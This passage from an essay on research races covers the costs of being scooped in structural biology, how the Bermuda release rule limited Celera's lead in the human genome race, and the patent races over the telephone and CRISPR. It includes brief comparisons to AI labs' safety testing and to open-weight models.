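Losing did more damage to careers than the 56–44 split suggests. Over the next five years, scooped scientists' other papers received 20 percent fewer citations. The drop was 34 percent for novices, who had been publishing for seven years or less, and 16 percent for veterans. Scooped novices were also 12 percent less likely to publish anything further in the life sciences during those five years. Hill and Stein found no clear change in the number of papers that scooped scientists published, so the main loss seems to have been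 attention. After ten years the effects were smaller and too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

#### Famous losers

A team's reputation can matter more to its share of citations than its place in the race. When two teams of similar reputation competed, the winner received about 55 percent of their combined citations. A high-reputation team that beat a low-reputation one received 65 percent. But when the low-reputation team won, it received only 46 percent, less than its rival.

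Hill and Stein explain this with a model of a busy reader. The reader estimates a paper's quality as *λs* + (1 − *λ*)*α*, where *s* is the reader's own impression, *α* is the average quality of work from labs of that standing, and *λ* is how much the reader trusts that impression. The first paper also gets a bonus, *f*, for priority. If the famous lab publishes second and its average is higher by *d*, readers are more likely to cite its paper when (1 − *λ*)*d* exceeds *f*. The archive's quality measures show very little difference between the two sides' structures, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the famous teams did better work.

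#### What scientists expect

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a project good enough for *Science*. The table compares the average answers of the 822 respondents to both the full data and a subset of races more like the one in the question. In that subset, at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, and the loser was still early in the publication process.

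| | Scientists' guess | Similar races | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 8% | 3% |
| Loser's chance of publishing | 67% | 98% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 13.5% | 21% |

Multiplying the first row by the third gives the share of citations that a team should expect to lose to this risk. It is 16 percent based on the scientists' guesses and about 1 percent based on the similar races. Some of the difference may come from how the scientists understood the question, since they may have counted rival papers that overlap with theirs in ways the archive can't detect. Only 9 percent of the people who received the survey answered it, and those who worry most about rivals may have been more likely to reply. But it would take a lot of bias to explain a gap that large.

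### Rushed structures

Scientists who fear coming second have a reason to stop work early. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model the choice of how long to spend on a project, *m*. The scientist picks the *m* that maximises

e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*].

*P* is the project's potential, or the value of a perfect answer, and *Q*(*m*) is the share of that potential the scientist achieves, which rises with time at a slowing rate. The first term discounts rewards that arrive later. In the brackets, *π* is the chance of finishing first, which falls as *m* grows, and *a* and *b* are the credit for first and second place. If *a* equals *b*, the brackets no longer depend on *m* and there is no reason to rush. The more *a* exceeds *b*, and the likelier a rival is, the sooner the scientist should stop. AI labs face a similar choice when they decide how long to spend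 on safety tests.

Projects with more potential attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will do the most important work fastest and worst. To test this, Hill and Stein took 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind, and estimated their potential from facts available beforehand, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They then combined three measures of quality, all of which the archive calculates or checks itself:

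- **Resolution** is the finest detail in the X-ray data. Below 1.5 ångströms, individual atoms are visible; above 4, their positions are meaningless.
- **R-free** measures how badly the finished model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it. A perfect fit scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
- **Ramachandran outliers** are places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle, which usually means a mistake.

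Hill and Stein compared protein structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Researchers took about two and a half months less to finish them after collecting the X-ray data, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap also appeared among projects by the same senior scientist, so careless scientists choosing the most exciting proteins can't fully explain it.

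#### Competition or difficulty?

To check whether important proteins are just harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which predicts quality well. This reduced the gap by only about 10 percent. For a stronger test, they looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve a wide variety of proteins and share the results. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about coming first.

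The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. Quality fell as potential rose in both groups, but much more steeply among the other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too. But the estimate would be too high if university labs took on the popular proteins that were hardest to solve, in ways that a protein's size doesn't capture.

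A more direct comparison gives weaker support. Structures in a race were finished about five months sooner than others, but their quality was practically the same. Hill and Stein reply that scientists rush because they fear a rival, and that a recorded race is a poor measure of that fear. They therefore compared human proteins, which are in demand for medicine, with proteins from other organisms. The human structures were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, took about two months less to finish and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. That drop in quality is large for such a small increase in the chance of a race, so something else about human proteins may be partly responsible.

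Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on that measure. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. Competition almost certainly makes scientists hurry, but how much it harms their work is less certain.

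#### The cost of doing it again

Lower quality matters for some uses. Designing a drug to fit a protein requires a resolution of roughly 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35 percent of the structures from outside the structural-genomics groups fall short of that. Later teams eventually recover about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the best version appears after an average of four years. Improving a structure usually requires growing new crystals and starting almost from scratch.

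Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, at $80,000 to $160,000 per structure. The lower figures are more believable. The highest counts every repeat of an earlier structure, although fewer than half improved on the original.

Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding this waste. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left that team to solve the structure, much as Bragg had left DNA to King's. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

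### Would a bigger prize be less evenly shared?

Most of these races had modest stakes, and most were close. The winning papers averaged 29 citations in five years, and the losers' structures came out about four months after the winners'. Hill and Stein also excluded the largest molecules, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells. Three scientists won the 2009 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for studying its structure.

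There is some evidence that coming second does more harm when the stakes are higher. In Hill and Stein's online appendix (2024), losing a race made a paper about 30 percent less likely to be among the top 10 percent by citations after ten years, and around 80 percent less likely to be among the top 1 percent. But only 1.2 percent of winners, or roughly nine papers, reached the top 1 percent, so the second figure is very uncertain. The races involving *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* are evidence against this pattern, because the citation penalty in them was only 13.5 percent. Credit is also easier to share through citations than through prizes, because a later author can cite both papers, whereas a Nobel committee can choose at most three people.

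Hill and Stein's sample introduces errors in both directions. They dropped races that ended within two weeks and pairs of papers that a journal published together, which would have excluded the three DNA papers of 1953. Including such ties would probably make the average split more even. But some losers had only part of their project scooped, and the order of release matched the order of publication in only 83 percent of the 99 races where both dates were available. Both problems would make the measured penalty too small.

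Winners also gained little besides credit. Patents on the shape of a protein were always rare, and the US Supreme Court ruled out patents on naturally occurring proteins in 2013. Once the archive released a structure, anyone could use it, including the losing team. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected their X-ray data but were still working when a rival's structure came out. Compared with teams scooped after depositing their structures, these teams were more likely to use an existing structure as a template, and they took 1.4 years longer. They often added further structures or studied what the protein did. Their papers received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners', though this figure excludes teams that gave up before depositing a structure.

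## The human genome race between Celera and the public project

The teams in Hill and Stein's races competed mainly for credit. In the race to sequence the human genome, or read the order of its roughly three billion bases, a private company called Celera Genomics competed against the publicly funded Human Genome Project and hoped to sell the result. How much Celera could sell depended largely on a rule that the public project had adopted two years before the company existed.

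### The Bermuda principles

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. Laboratories in six countries eventually took part, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing.

In February 1996, when 99 percent of the genome had yet to be sequenced, about fifty of the public project's scientists and administrators met in Bermuda. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reconstructs the meeting from its transcript and interviews. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran large laboratories in Britain and the United States, had been sequencing the DNA of a nematode worm and sharing the results daily. They proposed doing the same with human DNA. American policy at the time allowed laboratories six months to release their data.

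*Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting*, issued by HUGO, an international organisation of genome scientists, sets out what became known as the Bermuda principles. Large publicly funded laboratories were to release assembled stretches of sequence as soon as possible and send finished sequence to public databases immediately. Guyer's *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* sets a 24-hour limit for releasing unfinished stretches of 1,000 to 2,000 bases.

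Daily release of sequence data helped laboratories avoid repeating each other's work and made it obvious when one fell behind. It also kept the big laboratories from gaining a "privileged position" over everyone else who wanted to study the genome.

Patents were another reason for daily release. An invention must be new and not obvious to be patented, and a sequence already online is no longer new. Companies had been applying for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody knew, and daily release made those patents much harder to get. A laboratory that worked out what a gene did could still patent it, because American law allowed a year after publication to apply. The NIH could only discourage its laboratories from patenting, because the Bayh-Dole Act let them own what they invented with public money.

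Some scientists hated the principles. Maynard Olson, a leading geneticist, boycotted the meeting and later said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machines were working properly. Compliance was also uneven, and in 1997 some laboratories released data only once a quarter. But the main funders were willing to enforce the principles. Germany's research ministry had promised a group of drug companies three months' early access to German data. American officials wrote that a country with such a policy was not, by definition, taking part in the Human Genome Project, and by early 1998 the ministry had dropped the policy for the sequencing laboratories.

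### Celera enters the race

In May 1998, the *New York Times* reported that the geneticist Craig Venter was setting up a company with the maker of a new sequencing machine. The company, soon named Celera, planned to sequence the human genome within three years, at a much lower cost than the public project. It also planned to sell subscriptions to its database and to patent a limited number of genes that looked useful for medicine.

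Venter promised to release sequence data every three months. When the public project's leaders objected that this was too slow, he replied that a company didn't have to release anything, and that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (quoted in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*). He also suggested that the public project "could concentrate on the mouse genome" once Celera had done the human genome.

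Some people in the United States called for an end to the public project's funding. At a congressional hearing that June, Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, argued that Celera's promises were not binding and that its shareholders might decide to stop giving the data away. He cited the Bermuda principles as a reason to keep a public effort going. Celera never made the quarterly data releases it had promised.

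The public project survived and sped up. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and most of the work moved to five large centres, which bought the same machines as Celera. The project moved its completion date up from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft by 2001, so that most of the genome would be public as early as possible. Fear of a rival led it to publish something less complete, much as it seems to lead structural biologists to stop early. But here the same laboratories had the money to go back and finish the sequence.

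### Two ways to assemble a genome

Sequencing machines could read only about 500 bases at a time. Laboratories therefore broke many copies of the DNA into random fragments, read them, and used a computer to find places where the end of one fragment matched the beginning of another. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle. The human genome is a hard puzzle because many stretches recur in different places, so matching fragments may not belong together.

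The public project dealt with this by working clone by clone. Its laboratories first divided the genome into overlapping pieces of about 170,000 bases, which they copied in bacteria and placed on a map of the genome. They then broke up and reassembled each piece separately. A mistake could affect only a small region, and the laboratory already knew where that region belonged.

Celera used whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which skips the map and breaks up the entire genome at once. To help with the repeated stretches, Celera read both ends of longer fragments whose approximate length it knew, which showed roughly how far apart the two reads should be. The method had worked on a bacterium in 1995. With the human genome, the risk was that the computer would produce thousands of separate pieces of sequence that nobody could place.

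Venter predicted fewer than 5,000 unbroken stretches of sequence, while Olson predicted more than 100,000, far too many to place on the chromosomes. Waterston, Lander and Sulston add in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that the savings could not have been large, because mapping and preparing the DNA made up less than a tenth of the total cost.

### A negotiated tie

The race was worth a lot to investors. In March 2000, President Bill Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair issued a statement supporting the rapid release of raw genome data. Investors misread the statement as an attack on all gene patents, and the NASDAQ biotechnology index had what was then its second-largest daily loss.

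Neither side had a complete genome when Ari Patrinos, who ran the US Department of Energy's share of the public project, negotiated a truce. On June 26, 2000, Venter and Collins stood beside Clinton at the White House as he announced a "first survey" of the genome. The two sides published their drafts a day apart in February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. The public draft covered 94 percent of the genome, according to The Scientist's *The Human Genome Consortium paper*.

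The two sides therefore agreed to share priority, and it's hard to call either the runner-up. *Science* also let Celera publish without putting its data in a public database, as long as academic researchers could use the data for free on the company's website.

#### How much of Celera's genome was its own?

Weitzman, in *The Celera paper*, describes 300 Celera machines running for nine months and producing 175,000 reads a day. These reads covered each base about five times on average, half of what Venter had assumed in his prediction. Venter and colleagues (2001), in *The sequence of the human genome*, assembled the genome from these reads together with the public project's sequence, which Celera had downloaded and cut by computer into segments of 550 bases.

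Celera said it cut up the public sequence to break up any mistakes in it. Waterston and colleagues objected that, unlike random fragments, each segment overlapped the next by exactly half its length, without gaps, so a computer could easily put the public sequence back together. They tested this on chromosome 22, whose finished sequence was already available. An assembly program given evenly spaced segments that covered every base twice rebuilt the chromosome with half the sequence in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 bases. When the program was given random fragments that covered each base five times on average, as Celera's own reads did, the figure was only 11,000 bases.

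Even with this help, the whole-genome assembly was in almost 119,000 separate pieces. Celera's paper also presented a second assembly, for which Celera sorted the reads into regions using the public project's map. All of the paper's biological findings came from this second assembly.

Waterston, Lander and Sulston had led the public effort, so they had a stake in the answer, and Celera's scientists disputed their analysis for years. But the simulation is good evidence for their main claim that the 2001 paper presented neither an independent genome nor a fair test of Celera's method. They did not claim that the method couldn't work. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail et al., 2004) later reported a whole-genome shotgun assembly that Celera had made in 2001, so the company may have been able to produce a useful draft alone.

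The spillover was mostly from the public project to Celera. Celera could download the public laboratories' work every day, while they could not put Celera's data into a database that anyone could copy. The Bermuda principles reduced the value of winning, but they also made it cheaper for Celera to compete.

### What Celera had to sell

Celera protected its data with contracts. Anyone could look at the genome on its website or order a free DVD after agreeing not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for full access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to develop a product from the data also had to negotiate a licence.

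The economist Heidi Williams (2013) found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that 1,682 of the 27,882 known human genes, or 6 percent, were in Celera's 2001 draft but not yet in the public data. The public project released 1,047 of these in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Celera's lead therefore covered few of the known genes and lasted no more than about two years.

Venter said that drug companies paid Celera even though they expected the data to be public within two years, because they "didn't want to wait for it". Being early earned Celera millions of dollars a year, but only temporarily. The company stopped sequencing the human genome in 2001, and by 2003 the public databases contained every human gene it had. It moved into developing and manufacturing gene-based health products. Celera gained little from patents either. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, Venter received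 only 15 patents from human genome sequencing, mostly for work done before Celera.

### Did Celera's contracts slow research?

Williams also asked whether scientists did less with a gene while Celera controlled it. She began by comparing Celera's genes with others first sequenced in 2001, using a catalogue of research on how genes affect diseases and other traits.

| | Celera's genes | Other genes |
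|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
| Well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect of the contracts. Some public laboratories had targeted genes that already looked medically important, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. After Williams adjusted for earlier papers about each gene and for its position in the genome, the gaps ranged from about 12 percent of the average (for papers) to 28 percent (for tentative links).

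She then followed the same genes over time, which removes any fixed difference between them. Once a gene became public, the number of papers about it rose within a year and stayed higher. If researchers had only been holding back finished papers, the number would have risen briefly and then fallen.

Finally, Williams compared Celera's genes with one another. Earlier research on a gene did not predict whether the public project would release it in 2002 or 2003, so which genes spent the extra year under contract was close to random. The genes released later soon caught up in number of papers, but less was still known about what they did. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of about one year of research for each extra year of protection.

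Williams puts the overall reduction in research and product development at 20 to 30 percent, a rough summary of estimates that vary quite a bit, though all three comparisons point the same way. Total research may have fallen by less, because some scientists could have switched to other genes. The estimate also doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company's entry made the public project finish two years sooner, research on the other 94 percent of genes probably benefited.

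Celera's contracts could deter academics even though they were free to use the data for research and publish the results. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. The contracts could also deter companies, because a company with an idea for a test had to describe it to Celera to get a licence, and Celera was developing its own products.

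#### Why gene patents had no such effect

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, got a different answer for ordinary gene patents, finding that they had on average no important effect on later work. They matched the sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison with other genes would have been misleading, and they accounted for this in two ways.

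Both results can be right, because patents and Celera's contracts restrict different things. To get a patent, an inventor has to disclose the invention, so other scientists can read the sequence and begin working on it. They may need a licence if they develop a product, but many patent owners never pursue researchers. Celera's contracts applied before a scientist had seen the data. The average can also hide individual patents that did keep rivals out.

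### How the release rule limited the prize

Because the public laboratories released their sequence free every day, Celera could never own the whole genome. It could charge only for better organised data and for genes the laboratories hadn't yet sequenced. If the laboratories had kept their sequence private until the end, Celera would have had far more to sell in 2001, even if it had finished on the same day.

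The rule would have achieved much less if Celera had not had a well-funded competitor that followed it. If the public project had kept to its 2005 deadline, Celera might have had some genes to itself for four years instead of two. If the project had closed in 1998, it would have had little more data to release. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, could limit a leading lab's prize in a similar way. But most of their developers are free to stop releasing them, whereas the Bermuda laboratories' funders could cut off their money if they stopped releasing data.

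## Patent races over the telephone and CRISPR gene editing

Celera had to protect its data with contracts, and its lead lasted two years at most. A patent is much stronger because it lets its owner stop everyone else from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed period, even people who independently invented the same thing a day later. A patent should therefore be the surest way to turn a small lead into a complete victory. Patent protection came close to doing this for the telephone, giving one company most of the American market for about 17 years. Two groups have fought over the main American patents on CRISPR, a method of editing genes, since 2016, and both have meanwhile made money from the invention.

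### Bell and Gray

On February 14, 1876, a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf in Boston, filed a patent application for a way of sending sounds along a wire. On the same day, a lawyer for the Chicago inventor Elisha Gray filed a caveat describing a telephone. A caveat was a notice that an inventor was still working on an invention. If somebody else then applied for a patent on the same thing, the Patent Office would warn the inventor, who had three months to file a full application.

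The order of filing mattered only a little, although people often say that Bell won by a couple of hours. A caveat could hold up only applications that arrived after it. The examiner noticed the conflict and suspended Bell's application, then lifted the suspension when Bell's lawyers argued that their papers had come in first. But American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to file, so Gray could still have applied and tried to prove that his idea was older. He didn't, on his lawyer's advice, and the office issued Bell's patent on March 7.

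Neither man had yet made a telephone that could carry speech. Bell's application described the principle of making the current in the wire rise and fall in the same pattern as the sound waves. Gray's caveat described a device in which the speaker's voice moved a needle up and down in a liquid, changing how easily current could pass. On March 10, Bell sent his first intelligible sentence using a liquid transmitter much like Gray's.

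The resemblance led Bell's rivals to claim that his side had seen the caveat and added a passage to his application. In 1886 the examiner swore that he had shown Bell the caveat, although he had earlier sworn that he had not. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the charge that someone had altered the application between February 14 and February 19. Historians still argue about what Bell knew.

Bell's most dangerous competitor was Western Union, the big telegraph company, which had started a telephone business using inventions by Gray and Thomas Edison. In 1879 it settled with the Boston investors who owned Bell's patents. According to *Telephomania* (2014), they agreed that Western Union would keep to telegraphy and the investors to telephones. The Bell company also agreed to pay Western Union a fifth of its telephone rental income while the patents lasted. The runner-up therefore received a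 substantial sum, but it was a company that could afford a long lawsuit.

#### How much the patent covered

Bell's company sued its remaining rivals, and the Supreme Court heard the cases together. In 1888 it upheld Bell's patent by four votes to three. The dissenters believed that Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, had built telephones in his village workshop years before Bell. If one justice in the majority had joined them, the company would have lost its main patent with five years left to run.

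In *The Telephone Cases*, the U.S. Supreme Court majority also read Bell's patent broadly. It described his discovery as the process of putting the vibrations of speech onto a continuous current "by gradually changing its intensity", a process every practical telephone of the time used.

The physicist Amos Dolbear had tried to get around the patent with a telephone that worked slightly differently. He accepted that Bell had come first and disputed only how much the patent covered. The Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Horace Gray, American Bell Telephone Co. v. Dolbear* notes that Gray, who heard the case in a lower court in 1883, agreed that nobody can patent a principle, so Bell couldn't own the idea of sending speech by electricity. But Gray ruled that Bell could own his method, which Dolbear's telephone also used, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling. Anyone who wanted to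 talk to someone in another city had to use Bell's method, since a telegraph required a trained operator and carried only written messages.

### Telephone competition after the patents

Bell's first patent expired in March 1893 and his second in January 1894. According to Mises Wire, a free-market publication, the Bell company still held other patents, including one on an important transmitter, but the main legal barrier to competitors was gone.

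Thousands of independent telephone companies started up, many in small towns that Bell had ignored. From the start of 1894 to the start of 1908, the number of telephones in the United States rose from 266,000 to 6.1 million, while Bell's share fell from 89 percent to 50 percent, according to Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition*. Bell's revenue per telephone roughly halved after adjusting for inflation, probably because prices fell.

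Bell grew even as it lost half the market. It had about 237,000 telephones in 1894 and about three million in 1908, so even at lower prices its total revenue from them must have grown roughly sixfold. The public benefited too, as the number of telephones per person grew by 23.7 percent a year from 1894 to 1907, compared with 9.7 percent a year in the decade before competition. Cheaper equipment may explain some of the difference, but it's hard to believe that Bell would have cut prices so far without rivals.

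#### What the network was worth

A telephone is more useful when it reaches more people, which economists call a network effect. Suppose a town has 900 subscribers with Bell and 100 with an independent company, and the systems don't connect. A new customer who chooses Bell can call nine times as many people, so the independent has to be much cheaper or better to compete. If the systems do connect, the customer can call all 1,000 people either way and can choose on price and service. The larger company therefore has a strong reason to refuse to connect.

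Bell usually refused to connect with independent companies, even in places where it had never offered service. Some independents also opposed connection because they hoped to build a rival system. As a result, a business might keep several telephones on a desk to reach customers on different networks, an arrangement that Cybertelecom's *AT&T's Kingsbury Commitment and the end of telephone competition* (2017) calls "dual service".

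Bell began with nearly all of the telephones, but network effects protected its share of the market less than patents had, partly because most people's calls were local. A farmer who wanted to reach the doctor, the store and a dozen neighbours gained little from Bell's subscribers in Boston. In a town without Bell telephones, an independent company could sign up the doctor, the store and the neighbours, and so have the larger local network.

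Long-distance service was harder to match. Theodore Vail, who became Bell's general manager in 1878, planned from the start for the end of the patents. History of Computer Communications describes his strategy of building exchanges in all the major markets and connecting them, so that Bell could withstand the competition he expected in 1893 and 1894. The subsidiary that built the long lines, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), became the parent of the whole Bell system in 1899. Independents could wire a town fairly cheaply but had no comparable way to connect it to New York or Chicago. In 1900 AT&T also bought a patent on the loading coil, which let speech travel much farther along a wire, so its long-distance advantage was partly legal.

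#### How AT&T recovered

Vail had left in 1887, but he returned as AT&T's president in 1907, after a group of bankers led by J. P. Morgan took control. He thought competition wasteful and wanted a single national system. Under him AT&T bought many competitors and offered connections to independents that didn't compete with it directly.

*The Expansion of the Business*, a chapter from a 1910 history by Herbert Casson, who admired Bell, reports that 458,000 independent telephones were connected to Bell's lines in 1907 and another 350,000 in 1908. Together these were about a quarter of all independent telephones. Casson wrote that the companies that stayed out "had lost their dreams and their illusions". That was premature, because local competition continued for more than another decade, though prices stopped falling at about this time.

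In 1909 AT&T bought control of Western Union, which alarmed the government. On December 19, 1913, to settle a threatened antitrust case, AT&T vice-president Nathan Kingsbury promised that the company would sell its Western Union shares, let independents use its long-distance lines and stop buying competing companies without regulators' approval. These promises protected the remaining independents, but they also reduced the need for a second national network, and they didn't require two companies in the same town to connect with each other. In a town with two systems, the simplest way to connect all the customers was still for one company to buy the other.

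In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which made such mergers easier. *Era of Competition* (Sterling, Bernt and Weiss) dates the end of local competition to around that time. *Telephones* (King, 1922) puts AT&T's share of the business at about four-fifths. By the end of 1925, Bell had 12.7 million telephones and independent companies connected to its network had another four million, according to Time's *A. T. & T*.

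The patent therefore gave Bell most of the market whatever it charged, but only until a fixed date. After that, Bell's network didn't keep rivals out or stop them from forcing prices down. The network helped AT&T win the market back, but AT&T also needed bankers' money to buy its competitors and, eventually, the consent of Congress. The recovery took more than a decade, so it is poor evidence that network effects alone are enough for the first company to win the market.

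### The CRISPR race

Bacteria defend themselves against viruses with a system called CRISPR. They store fragments of DNA from viruses that have attacked them and copy the fragments into short strands of RNA. If the same virus returns, the RNA guides a protein to the matching DNA, and the protein cuts it. One such protein, Cas9, needs two strands of RNA, one that matches the target and another that holds the first strand and the protein together.

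In June 2012 Martin Jinek, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues reported that they could make Cas9 cut DNA in a test tube at sites they chose. They also combined the two RNA molecules that guide Cas9 in bacteria into one, called a single guide RNA. To aim Cas9 at a different gene, a laboratory needed only a new guide RNA, whereas the gene-editing tools already in use, zinc finger nucleases and TALENs, needed a new protein for each target.

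Virginijus Šikšnys, a biochemist in Vilnius, had independently found that Cas9 could be aimed in this way, though his team hadn't made the single guide. He sent a paper to *Cell* in April 2012, before the other group submitted theirs, but the journal rejected it without review. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that September. Šikšnys shared the 2018 Kavli Prize with Doudna and Charpentier, but only the two of them received the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

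#### Into human cells

The next step was to make Cas9 work in eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and include those of plants, animals and people. Most of the money would be in that use. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Decision on Priority* (2026) quotes a CRISPR scientist, Rodolphe Barrangou, who heard the results at a conference on June 21, 2012, a week before they were published. He recalled that "the race was on" to publish first, and that he and his colleagues had no doubt someone would succeed.

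Feng Zhang, at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, had been working on CRISPR since 2011. The board found that his team had edited eukaryotic cells by October 5, 2012. Doudna and Charpentier's side dates its success to October and November. Laboratories led by George Church and Keith Joung at Harvard, Jin-Soo Kim in Seoul and a scientist named Chen at the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich also succeeded within months. Zhang's and Church's papers came out together in *Science* in January 2013.

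This pattern fits Merton's account of simultaneous discovery. Once everyone could see the problem and the likely solution, six groups solved it at nearly the same time. Zhang was probably only weeks ahead of the next group, and the other groups didn't need his work to finish.

### The American patent fight

Doudna and Charpentier's side filed its first patent application on May 25, 2012. Lawyers call this side CVC, after the University of California, the University of Vienna and Charpentier. Broad filed several months later but, as ThePrint reports, asked for accelerated examination and received the first patent in 2014.

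Both sides filed before March 2013, when the United States began giving patents to the first to file, so the older rule applied, as it had to Bell and Gray. Under that rule, a patent goes to the first team to make an invention work, but a slower team can still win if it conceived of the invention first and then worked on it diligently. In patent law, conception means having an idea complete enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research.

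| Date | Who ruled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Patent board | Editing eukaryotic cells is a separate invention, so Broad keeps its patents |
| September 2018 | Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents | Agrees with the board |
| February 2022 | Patent board | Broad was first to edit eukaryotic cells |
| May 2025 | Federal Circuit | The board misapplied the test for conception and must decide again |
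| March 2026 | Patent board | Broad was first |

The fight should have ended in 2018. But *A "Bare Hope of A Result"* (Sherkow, 2025) recounts that a new examiner then granted CVC a patent on Cas9 editing in all types of cell, for reasons that are still unclear. The grant set off the second contest.

#### A page in a notebook

CVC relies on a page dated March 1, 2012 from Jinek's laboratory notebook. It shows Cas9, the joined RNA and a label reading "target DNA in mammalian cell". If that page contained the complete invention, CVC was seven months ahead of Broad.

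In 2022 the board said it didn't, mainly because the scientists later reported failures and doubts. The Federal Circuit disagreed with this reasoning. As White & Case's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Standard for Patent Conception in Ongoing CRISPR Dispute* explains, inventors don't have to know their invention will work. The court told the board to consider whether the doubts had led to real changes in the design, and whether other laboratories had succeeded using routine methods.

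The Patent Trial and Appeal Board considered both and reached the same conclusion. In July 2012 Jinek had written that a failed experiment in worms involved "just too many parameters to optimize at this point". In October he and Doudna were still discussing new designs for the RNA. The board concluded from this that they were still working out what the invention required. It also found that the laboratories that had succeeded so quickly were more capable than an ordinary scientist in the field, so their success was weak evidence of what ordinary skill could achieve.

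That may be a good reason for a judge to discount their speed. But an estimate of how long a lead lasts should be based on the most capable laboratories, because they are the ones in the race.

CVC also argued that Zhang had got the invention from its scientists. CVC says that two days before their paper came out, one of the paper's peer reviewers, Luciano Marraffini, sent Zhang the sequence of the single guide RNA from the manuscript. The board rejected the argument because CVC did not yet have a complete invention to pass on, so it did not need to decide how much the sequence had helped Zhang.

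Sherkow criticised the Federal Circuit's ruling before the board reconsidered the case. He thinks conception depends on what was in the inventors' minds, and that the success of other laboratories is poor evidence of that. He also finds it contradictory to call the field "highly unpredictable" while suggesting that routine skill was enough. His objections are persuasive, and they make the board's second decision less surprising. Still, the dispute has depended on legal definitions at least as much as on who did what in 2012.

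CVC's lawyers cited the Supreme Court's telephone decision. Like CVC, Bell had applied for a patent before his invention worked, but the court decided that he had described it clearly enough for a skilled person to make it. CVC's first two applications failed a similar test because they gave no specific instructions for using Cas9 in eukaryotic cells.

#### The position in December 2026

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Judgment* (2026) finally refused CVC's claims in 14 applications. Broad kept priority over CVC on 13 patents and one application, according to Morrison Foerster's *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP*. Tesfaye reports in *PTAB Reaffirms Broad's Priority in CRISPR-Cas9 Interference* that CVC appealed again in May 2026. No ruling had been reported by December.

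Even a final victory over CVC wouldn't settle who owns the invention. Sigma-Aldrich and ToolGen, a Korean company that holds the rights to Kim's work, also claim to have been first. The law firm WSGR noted in April 2026 that these contests were still paused and that ownership might take several more years to resolve. The earliest patents expire in 2033, though a successful applicant's patent term can be extended to make up for the time spent in these proceedings.

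### Who was paid for the first CRISPR therapy

In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease and the first medicine based on CRISPR. Vertex Pharmaceuticals developed it with CRISPR Therapeutics, a company co-founded by Charpentier, whose side was losing the patent fight.

Broad had given a different company, Editas Medicine, exclusive rights to use its patents in medicines, according to an Editas announcement on Webull. Days after the approval, Vertex agreed to pay Editas $50 million for a licence, up to $50 million more later, and annual fees of $10 million to $40 million until 2034. Editas had to share the money with Broad and Harvard. Casgevy's American list price is $2.2 million, so the first payment equalled the price of about 23 treatments.

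Broad's side thus earned a good fee from a medicine it hadn't developed, and CVC's allies got to sell it. Sherkow thinks that Broad has granted most licences for human treatments, but that agricultural licences are more evenly divided. The seed company DuPont Pioneer obtained rights from both sides, so it didn't have to guess which would win.

### Why the telephone prize was larger

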